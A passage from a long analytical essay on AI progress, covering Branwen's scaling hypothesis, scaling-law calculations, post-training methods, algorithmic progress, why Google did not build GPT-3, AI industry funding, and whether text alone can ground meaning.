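The early gains are large and need no understanding of the subject, but the later ones are tiny. In Branwen's example sentence, Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun there, but a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random makes an error of only one bit at that word. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, this adds less than 0.02 bits per character.

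According to Branwen, once a model has learned spelling and grammar, most of its remaining errors involve facts, causes and how people reason. It may predict that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or describe a character as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead. It may lose track of what each guest at a dinner knows about the others' schemes. The model can remove such errors only by learning these things. A model that predicted every text as well as a person could would therefore have to understand what the person understands, at least well enough to do any job that consists of writing.

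A network might memorize instead of understanding. Branwen accepts that memorizing comes first, because it is easier, and that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for a general method of addition. But the web contains far more arithmetic than that. Once a table of sums takes up more space than the method, training should favour the method.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-3 partly support this. After seeing examples, the model correctly answered 80% of sums with numbers of up to three digits. There are a million such sums, and when the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of them, they found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorized most of the answers. But it got only 9% of five-digit sums right, and a child who has learned to carry digits does not fail that way. GPT-3 had learned more than a table of answers, but not a fully general method of addition.

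Branwen called the argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him, because it felt like a magic trick. He pointed out that computer science has other methods that are universal in theory and useless in practice, some of which would need a computer bigger than the universe. Prediction could have been another. Subtle reasoning affects so few characters that a model might need more text than exists to learn it. The models might have had to be impossibly large, or they might have absorbed facts without ever learning to reason. Some necessary ability might also have required a different design.

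He thought GPT-3 had resolved most of these doubts. He had expected the gains to start flattening by 100 billion weights, but at 175 billion they had not. He even suspected that recurrent networks would have worked, and that the transformer's advantage was mainly efficiency. The argument gives a reason to expect more ability from lower error, but it doesn't show which abilities will appear at which level of error. He knew of nobody who had predicted that, and he could not say what a larger model would learn.

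### The scaling formula

The error itself was much easier to predict. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that it falls smoothly as models, data and computation grow. The GPT-3 paper fitted this curve:

loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Since 3,640^(−0.048) is about 0.675, the predicted loss is 2.57 × 0.675 = 1.73. With 1,000 times as much computation, the second factor falls to 0.484 and the predicted loss falls to 1.24.

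Because the exponent is small, each doubling of computation lowers the loss by only 3.3%, and halving the loss would take about 1.9 million times as much computation.

Branwen compared the 1.73 with a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2 and concluded that GPT-3 had cut the loss in half. The units appear not to match. He got the figure for GPT-2 by taking a logarithm to base 2, which gives bits. The formula uses natural logarithms, which give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In matching units the comparison is:

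| | Nats per token | Bits per token | Equivalent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 equally likely tokens |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's computation | 1.24 | 1.80 | 3.5 |

GPT-3's loss was therefore about 25% lower than GPT-2's, not 50%, and even this is approximate because OpenAI measured the two models on different collections of text. The correction doesn't hurt Branwen's case and may help it. A smaller fall in loss had brought the new abilities, and the projected fall for the next thousandfold increase was 28%, slightly more than the 25% that had produced them.

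The formula has no lower limit, so with enough computation it predicts a loss of almost zero, which no model of real text can reach. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a lower limit, which they estimated at 1.69 nats per token. That number can't be compared directly with GPT-3's 1.73, because they used different text and a different vocabulary, but it suggests that a curve without a limit is a poor guide across a factor of 1,000.

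A token of English averages about four characters, so GPT-3's 2.5 bits per token is roughly 0.6 bits per character, slightly better than Branwen's figure for humans. The human figure is a rough estimate. In 1951, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, asked people to guess upcoming letters and got a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. But Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people directly in 2022 and found them worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3.

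Models evidently became better than people at predicting the next word long before they could do most of what people can. A model can predict better on average because it knows more names, set phrases and page formats, and still do worse on the few words that depend on reasoning. Branwen's argument was about a model that predicts every text as well as a person does, which is a much stronger condition than doing as well on average. The argument still holds, but a model's average loss can't show whether it meets that condition.

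### What developers added after GPT-3

GPT-3 had only gone through pretraining, so it often ignored requests. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on instructions with good responses and then on human preferences between its answers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. For the largest model, this training took about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used in pretraining. The model also followed some instructions in other languages and about computer code, although nearly all the examples in this training were in English. The training probably changed how the model used what it had already learned from prediction, since it seems too little to have taught the model French or programming.

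Reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check changed the models more. A model trained only to predict text is trained to match whatever the author wrote, including mistakes. If students on a forum usually get a problem wrong, the best prediction is a wrong answer. Rewarding only correct solutions can lead the model to methods that are rare in the text or missing from it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model to get much of its ability this way. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

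Writing out steps helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a problem that needs more calculation needs more tokens. The steps can improve the answer even when, as Sunehag notes, they do not faithfully show what determined it. A user can also have the same model try several lines of reasoning and combine them, or revise an answer after feedback. These methods don't change the model's weights, but training it on the successful attempts does, and it then needs less work to solve similar problems.

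Models learn to use tools through the same combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning. A model learns what a calculator or a software library does from text in pretraining, then learns when to use one through reinforcement learning with working tools. Demand for this training has grown quickly. By February 2026, nearly half of the new model-training projects at Scale AI, which supplies training data, involved reinforcement learning environments, according to Scale's figures in Sunehag.

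Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released late in 2026 make it possible to separate the contribution of the later stages from that of pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's. This is the same Jared Kaplan who led the 2020 study, now Anthropic's chief science officer. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives the numbers:

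| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so a Claude model's loss can't be compared with a GPT model's. Within OpenAI's series, o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

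Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, inferred from OpenAI's data that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages. This is consistent with the timing of general progress. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models.

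Pachocki nonetheless regards the other methods as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. There is good reason to think reinforcement learning, at least, depends on that training. A network with random weights would produce random tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 it would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would earn almost no rewards to learn from. Pretraining makes the first successes possible. But "harnessing" understates the contribution of reinforcement learning, which took OpenAI from GPT-4o to o3 while measured skill at prediction stayed the same.

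Pretraining has since started to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 through 2025. Improvement in capability scores did not speed up to match, as Radar Digital notes in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The faster fall in loss could be partly a measurement artefact, because OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. However, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, which makes it less likely that the acceleration is entirely an artefact.

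### How much came from better algorithms

Size explains only part of recent progress, although the scaling hypothesis emphasizes it. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, so these models used less than about 320 times as much. By the GPT-3 formula, 320 times as much computation would lower the loss only to 1.31 nats, which is still above Branwen's projection for a thousandfold increase.

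*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the limit of 10²⁶ covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Anthropic also has a stake in the claim, because it has been asking for legal thresholds based on training computation to be lowered from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, and 机器之心 reads the disclosure as support for that position. The claim is still credible, since a company seldom gains by telling rivals how little computation they would need to catch up.

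Researchers usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean any reduction in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, through better algorithms or better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term something of a misnomer for this reason. A clear example came in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and outperformed one with 280 billion that had used the same amount of computation, because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as many tokens.

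Estimates of the overall rate differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains directly. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient, a combined factor of about 44 in six years, or less than twofold a year.

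Much of the difference probably comes from scale. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and many improvements help only large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for networks that, like the translation network Drexler cited, divide the work among many small "experts". Such a design might save 10% in a small training run and make a large one four times more efficient. In that case, it makes little sense to divide the credit for progress between algorithms and computation, since each makes the other more effective. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies need it to run the experiments that find better algorithms.

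The gains that Patel and Han attribute to data came from collecting more text and choosing it better. In 2019 the standard public collection contained about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025 developers were collecting text from the entire web and training separate programs to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models mattered less. The main benefit of that work may have been to make very large training runs possible, which they could not have measured with their small models.

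## Why did Google not build GPT-3, and what have companies funded since?

Google had invented the transformer, had far more computing power than OpenAI, and employed people who wanted to train much larger language models. Yet OpenAI built GPT-3, despite having a fraction of Google's money. Google made two separate choices, which may have different explanations. Up to 2020, it did not put enough chips and people behind any one language model to match GPT-3. From late 2020 to 2022, it had comparable models but did not release them to the public.

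### Branwen's diagnosis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen doubted that Google Brain or DeepMind, both owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, already had a private equivalent of GPT-3. They had the hardware, budgets and staff, but he thought they did not believe in scale the way OpenAI's leaders did.

He called Google Brain "entirely too practical and short-term focused" for such an expensive speculation. It had built some very large networks that divide work among small "experts", but he suspected it did so mostly because it hoped to use them in Google Translate. His view matches the policy that Google's research managers described in 2012.

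DeepMind did want AGI, but Branwen thought it expected to build it piece by piece. On this view, a general intelligence needs separate modules for abilities such as memory and exploration, as a mammal's brain does. Each module may take a lot of computation, but researchers have to invent it first. A rat has most of the same modules as a person, so a laboratory could aim for a rat-level system and enlarge it later. This would explain why DeepMind spent heavily on AlphaZero once it had an algorithm that worked, yet spent years making small improvements on Atari games. Google's money also allowed DeepMind to be patient.

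OpenAI had no comparable patron, and could not beat DeepMind by doing the same work with fewer people. According to Branwen, it therefore had little to lose by betting on scale, because if the bet failed, it would remain the minor laboratory it would have been anyway. As an illustration with invented figures, a laboratory with a 5% chance of leading the field by the usual route should accept a gamble that offers a 20% chance, but a laboratory with a 60% chance should refuse it.

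But Google could have paid for GPT-3 without giving up anything else. Branwen estimated that its final training run used about $5 million of computation, only about twice as much computation as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. The whole research project cost more than that, but Alphabet's revenue in 2022 was nearly $283 billion, or $5 million about every nine minutes. OpenAI also had money by then, since Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it in 2019. The lack of a patron may explain why OpenAI looked for a large bet, but it can't explain why Google didn't make the same bet alongside its other research.

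### OpenAI's early years

Much of OpenAI's early work was on reinforcement learning, in video games and with robots, rather than on language models. In 2019 one of its programs beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2, and another controlled a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube.

In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* (2024), David Luan, who joined OpenAI as roughly its thirtieth employee and ran its engineering, said that one of his jobs was to explain how OpenAI was different from a smaller version of Google Brain. OpenAI set itself apart by moving away from letting researchers choose their own projects. Management picked a few large scientific results and pursued them whether or not the methods were new. Luan gave much of the credit to Ilya Sutskever, who kept insisting that the world would be covered in data centres.

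The work on Dota helped to persuade them. Wojciech Zaremba, another founder, recalled in an interview quoted by Branwen that people had said current reinforcement learning stood no chance at the game. Some at OpenAI had thought the method might be a dead end. But existing methods worked "extremely well" at sufficient scale. OpenAI's confidence in scale in 2020 therefore came partly from its own experiments in a field that had little to do with text.

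Luan came to think that games were an inefficient route to AGI, because a program that starts from nothing has to rediscover everything people know about the world. Imitating what people have written is a shortcut. OpenAI applied what it had learned about scale to text instead of games. Branwen described OpenAI's 2020 strategy accurately, but that strategy was less settled in OpenAI's first years than his account suggests.

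### How Google Brain shared its chips

Luan, who later spent about a year leading Google's work on large language models, blamed the way Google Brain allocated its chips. Researchers used credits to buy computing time at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to train a very large model had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own experiments.

If each of 20 colleagues had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance of all 20 agreeing would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A researcher could improve the odds by asking people who already liked the idea, but at OpenAI a manager could decide without needing everyone to agree.

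Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, was at Google and already talking about a model with a trillion weights. Luan said he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was training GPT-3, because he assumed Shazeer would finish first. He thinks Google would have won if it had given Shazeer half its chips.

This account is flattering to OpenAI, but Shazeer confirmed its main fact in February 2025, when he and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that everyone at Google Brain had one credit and that people could pool them. He also defended the system, arguing that when managers hand out chips, every group has a reason to report that its project is going well, whereas people who spend their own credits will drop a failing idea sooner.

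Some people at Google Brain did believe in scale. Dean recalled an early project that trained a network about 50 times larger than any before it, on 16,000 processor cores. The network learned to recognize cats from unlabeled YouTube frames, and Dean concluded that Google should keep making networks bigger. A lack of belief therefore only partly explains why Google Brain did not build GPT-3. The laboratory also had no easy way to commit as a whole to an idea that only a few people believed in, and its leaders did not believe in it strongly enough to change the rules. Sergey Brin admitted at Stanford in December 2025 that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little about eight years earlier, just after the transformer paper (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025).

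### The models Google kept private

Google and DeepMind soon had large language models, but people outside could not use them.

| Date | Laboratory | Model | Weights | Access for outsiders at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Google | Meena | 2.6 billion | None |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 billion | By application, from mid-2020 |
| December 2020 | DeepMind | Gopher | 280 billion | None |
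| May 2021 | Google | LaMDA | Up to 137 billion | Recorded conversations only |
| April 2022 | Google | PaLM | 540 billion | None |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | Not disclosed | Free to the public |

Gopher is the best test of what Branwen wrote about DeepMind. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) dates it to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It had 60% more weights than GPT-3 and was trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion. Nearly half of its training text came from web pages that DeepMind collected in November 2020, so the full run almost certainly began after GPT-3 came out. In October 2020, Branwen had noted that no model had come near GPT-3. DeepMind produced one within about two months but did not announce it until December 2021 (DeepMind, 2021).

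DeepMind had changed course faster than Branwen expected from a laboratory he considered too rigid to admit a mistake. Gopher's documentation even listed research into how strong language models could contribute to AGI as an intended use. But DeepMind had waited for someone else to show that the method worked, and its own results gave it some reason to keep looking for other methods. Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison, but greater size helped much less with logic and mathematics than with reading comprehension or fact-checking.

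Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023), a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, traces Google's chatbot to a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. The first version, Meena, learned from 40 billion words of public conversations on social media. Its developers asked to release it in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

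Shazeer joined the project, and the team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. He and De Freitas told colleagues that it would change how people searched the internet. They tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and the Assistant team ran experiments with it. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed an audience two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the planet Pluto and a paper airplane. Pichai later asked Shazeer and De Freitas personally to stay, but would not promise a release. They left at the end of 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose chatbots imitate characters such as Socrates. By 2023 all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google, most of them to start companies.

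Google had a capable chatbot, Meena, before ChatGPT, but it did not have a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. GPT-3 was 67 times larger than Meena, which Google had built only for conversation.

### Why Google held them back

Google had good reason to worry about its reputation. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users got it to praise Hitler. In late 2020 Google dismissed the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru after a dispute over a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA, though the company said she had resigned. In 2022 it fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. A Google spokesman told the Journal there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could use safely every day.

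Concern about reputation explains why Google did not release LaMDA, but not why it did not train a model like GPT-3 sooner. A lab can train a model without planning to release it, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

Search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue, was another reason for caution. People familiar with the company told the Journal that executives feared for its reputation and its search business. A chatbot could have displaced adverts and reduced the traffic Google sent to publishers, with whom it already had long-running disputes. The sources were anonymous, and because both fears were reasons to delay, we can't tell from their accounts how much either one mattered.

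Dean gave Patel a different reason. Google judged its chatbots by the standard of search, where the answer should ideally be right every time, and the chatbots often made things up. It did not appreciate how useful they could be for tasks that nobody would give a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet or summarizing a text. Yet Google had evidence that people would like such a system, because its own staff had enjoyed talking to Meena over lunch during the pandemic lockdowns. Dean is not a neutral witness, and his explanation is kinder to Google than the idea that it feared for its advertising business. But it is plausible, because the company's measures of success had all come from narrow products.

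The cost of running a chatbot mattered more than the cost of training one. By 2025 Google was handling about 10 million searches a minute. Answering them all with a language model at one cent each would have cost about $53 billion a year, nearly a fifth of Alphabet's revenue in 2022. The one cent is an assumption, and Google could have started with far fewer users. Still, the potential cost gave Google a reason to keep language models out of its main product. OpenAI had no search engine, so it did not share this concern.

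Chance also played a part. Lemoine told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, but decided against it when his claims caused controversy inside the company. Lemoine had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, Google came close to being first. OpenAI was sometimes cautious too, and initially withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Shazeer thought the idea of a large language model was partly "in the air", but some group still had to build one. Luck probably had more influence on which company built it than on whether any company would.

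The best-supported explanation for Google's late start is how Google Brain allocated its resources and its leaders' limited belief in scale. Google seems to have kept its chatbots unreleased out of caution about accuracy and its reputation, and its search business probably reinforced that caution.

### What ChatGPT changed

In May 2022 Branwen predicted in a follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. They would instead use the models out of sight, for example to rank search results, while start-ups produced the striking applications. He later marked this as his most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT was a "Sputnik moment", he wrote, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular a somewhat better model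 with a more convenient interface would become.

The forecast was reasonable while Google's rivals were also cautious. Once those rivals became less cautious, holding back a chatbot no longer protected Google's search business. In February 2023, Microsoft, which had only a small share of the search market to lose, announced a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before.

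Alphabet's shares fell sharply after a demonstration of Bard included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, Fortune (2023) reported. The company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have been reacting less to the error than to Google's rush to catch up, so the fall does not necessarily show that Google's earlier caution was justified. Google told its staff that Bard was not meant to be a search engine, but admitted that it could not stop people from using it as one.

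The large companies lowered their standard for release but kept some guardrails. Google said that because of the excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google still tested Bard before making it widely available, and Microsoft limited the length of Bing's conversations within weeks, after some disturbing replies. Branwen's claim that the panic made the companies remove all their guardrails is therefore too strong.

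In April 2023 Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, and the combined laboratory concentrated on the Gemini models. Managers now assigned most of the chips. Shazeer, who returned to Google in 2024, told Patel that this had increased collaboration and reduced duplication, where five groups might once have built the same thing. He wanted to restore some of the old freedom because researchers had become less willing to abandon a failing project. Google also published less of what it learned. When asked whether Google should have kept the transformer secret, Shazeer said it had probably needed to see other companies succeed to recognize how large the opportunity was.

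According to Branwen, the turn to Gemini ended work on Gato, DeepMind's attempt to train one network to play games, control robots and hold conversations. He says similar projects returned only about two years later, once language models could handle images and other data.

Google's founders also returned. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" on Gemini, that Page was involved more strategically, and that they helped secure the resources for very large models. Brin, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* (2025), explained Google's delay by saying it had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. He said OpenAI "ran with it", which he called a super smart insight.

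### What companies fund in 2025 and 2026

Money is no longer the obstacle it was when spending a few million dollars on one model seemed extravagant. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). These plans total about $740 billion, up from roughly $410 billion for the same companies in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

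These figures do not show how much the companies spend on language models. They include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and a company may rent much of its capacity to customers. The same chips can train a model on video or run a simulated robot. The spending shows that the companies expect AI to need a great deal of computation, which is compatible with several views about how to reach AGI.

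Meta's reorganization is better evidence of research priorities. The company, then called Facebook, set up a basic research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. FAIR published openly and worked on many subjects. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. That October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, while continuing to hire for the team building its most advanced models.

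LeCun, who thinks language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta at the end of 2025. He founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to develop world models, which are internal representations that a system can use to predict what will happen. In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The amount raised was large for a company without a product, but Meta planned to spend more than that on capital projects every three days in 2026.

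Microsoft presents its strategy as more limited. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence". He proposed systems that would far outperform people in particular domains, such as medical diagnosis, while remaining under human control. On the DeepMind scale, these would be superhuman but narrow, like Stockfish. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had restricted it from pursuing AGI independently until the two companies revised the contract in October 2025.

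Microsoft's best-known medical result shows that a narrow product can depend on a general model. In June 2025 the company described software that used general language models to play a panel of physicians, who proposed diagnoses and ordered tests. It correctly diagnosed about 85% of 304 difficult published cases, against 20% for a group of doctors, though the comparison was unfair to the doctors because they had to work without colleagues or reference books. Microsoft could start from models already trained on a great deal of medical text, whereas IBM had tried to build medical expertise on top of a quiz-playing system.

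DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, got its money from an unusual source, a hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng founded the laboratory in 2023 with funds from High-Flyer, which he had co-founded and which had bought thousands of NVIDIA chips before the United States restricted their export. Liang said the aim was AGI, and that venture investors were a poor match because they wanted products and returns too soon. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and the company released the model's weights for anyone to use.

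DeepSeek is a useful comparison for Branwen's argument about OpenAI, because it shows that patient funding frees a laboratory to choose an unpopular approach but does not ensure that it will. DeepSeek had a patron and did not need to impress outside investors, yet it also bet on large language models. That bet was much safer by 2023, because GPT-3 and ChatGPT had shown that the method worked.

### Does the industry concentrate too much on language models?

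François Chollet, a former Google engineer who designed a well-known test of abstract reasoning, said in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He argued that OpenAI's success had led the leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement over language models had drawn money and talent away from everything else.

There is evidence for both effects. Shazeer and Dean confirmed that Google publishes less. Gato, which took a different approach, lost its place to a language model. Even Branwen, who supports scaling, wrote in 2022 that the usual methods work so well that they "suck all the oxygen out of more exotic data". He was referring to his hope that networks might learn from recordings of human brains.

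The size of Chollet's estimate is much harder to justify. When he spoke, only four years had passed since GPT-3, and little more than one since OpenAI had withheld the technical details of GPT-4. Even if research towards AGI had stopped completely in May 2020, it would have lost only four years by then. The rest of the delay would have to come later, as neglected ideas took longer to mature, which is possible but nobody can measure it. The estimate also depends on language models contributing little to AGI, which is the main point in dispute.

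Funding for approaches other than language models can grow even if their share of the total shrinks. To take invented figures, if they received half of a $1 billion research budget before the boom and 5% of a $20 billion budget after it, their funding would have doubled. Researchers are scarcer than money, so a start-up working on another approach may still have trouble hiring. Even so, most papers at the leading conferences in 2025 were about something other than language models. Research is probably more concentrated on language models inside companies, which have the largest computers.

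Large companies also continue to fund other approaches. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released to a small group of testers in August 2025, generates a scene that a user can move around in, and predicts how it will change in response. Its SIMA program learns to play many video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse as a person would. Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video, while LeCun was still there. Dean told Patel that Google had barely begun to train on visual data, and that a model that took actions while learning would do much better than one that passively observed a large dataset. Neither Google nor Meta publishes what it spends on such work, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a serious alternative or a small hedge.

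Some researchers have left large companies to start their own. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience. An episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data* with Silver and his colleague Lasse Espeholt calls the goal a "superlearner". In early 2026, the press reported that Silver was seeking about $1 billion. Chollet co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, in 2025 to combine neural networks with programs that write other programs.

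A billion dollars would have paid for GPT-3's final training run about 200 times at Branwen's estimate, though it won't pay for a data centre like Google's or Meta's. A new laboratory with that much money can therefore afford to test whether its method improves with scale. If it does, the large companies have the chips to copy the method and the money to hire the researchers behind it. Google did both with chatbots, and reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal with Character Technologies that brought Shazeer back.

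## What can a system learn about the world from text alone?

Text-only models learn much about how the world is arranged, including roughly where its cities are. They learn less about how things look, sound and feel, and least about how people move and handle them. This matters to companies that have built their most general systems mainly on text. Some philosophers and linguists have argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Since 2022, researchers have tested related claims by examining what information networks store and whether they use it.

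### The argument that form does not give meaning

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each definition leads only to more Chinese words. A person who already spoke another language might manage by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as people do when they decipher ancient scripts. Harnad thought the task impossible for a learner with no first language, even with the whole of Chinese literature, including all its computer programs. Learning from such a collection is close to how GPT-3 was pretrained thirty years later.

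His solution was grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. On this view, a learner needs to connect only a basic set of words directly to the senses, and can then build other words out of those. A child who can recognize horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then identify the first zebra she sees.

Harnad noted that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for theories of the human mind and not for AI in general, because an engineer who gets all the performance they want from ungrounded symbols has no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He suspected, though, that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. A critic who wants to apply his argument to AGI has to show that some ability depends on grounding.

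It is also unclear whether the argument covers neural networks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticizing only symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Harnad even proposed that neural networks could supply the missing connection by learning to recognize horses from their appearance. But those networks would receive sensory input, while a text-only model receives only tokens, which are as arbitrary as the words in the dictionary. In *Language writ large*, Harnad maintains that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding. He suggests that their coherence may come partly from constraints present in human language at large scale.

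The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in a 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics but has never seen the islands taps the cable. After a long time it can predict how one of them will reply to the other, so it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well, but then the remaining islander writes that a bear is attacking, that she has only some sticks, and that she needs advice. The octopus cannot help, because it knows nothing about bears or sticks except how the words occur.

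Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a model trained only on language has only one side of this relation, and so cannot learn the relation itself. They also gave the example of a system trained on many Java programs but never on their inputs or outputs, which could not be expected to run one. They accepted that training text that also recorded what programs should produce would supply some of the meaning. Their argument is therefore weaker for text that includes such results, and weaker still for models that learn by running code.

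### What writers leave in the text

The octopus fails partly because it has overheard so little. Two islanders may never mention bears, but the web contains many accounts of bear attacks and much advice about them. A model trained on that text could give an islander facing a bear useful instructions. Bender and Koller would reply that the islander, not the model, gives the instructions their meaning. They may be right about meaning, but their argument then gives no reason to expect the model to fail, and most definitions of AGI concern performance.

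Text contains information about the world because its writers perceive the world. Suppose a text gives the distance from Ashby to Barton as 3 kilometres, from Barton to Carley as 4, and from Carley to Ashby as 5. These distances fit only a triangle with a right angle at Barton. A thousand towns have 499,500 distances between them, but 2,000 coordinates are enough to calculate them all, so a model that has to predict many such statements can save space by storing a map. The distances don't determine which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image, so a reader who knew only the distances could tell which town is nearest to Ashby but not which direction it is in.

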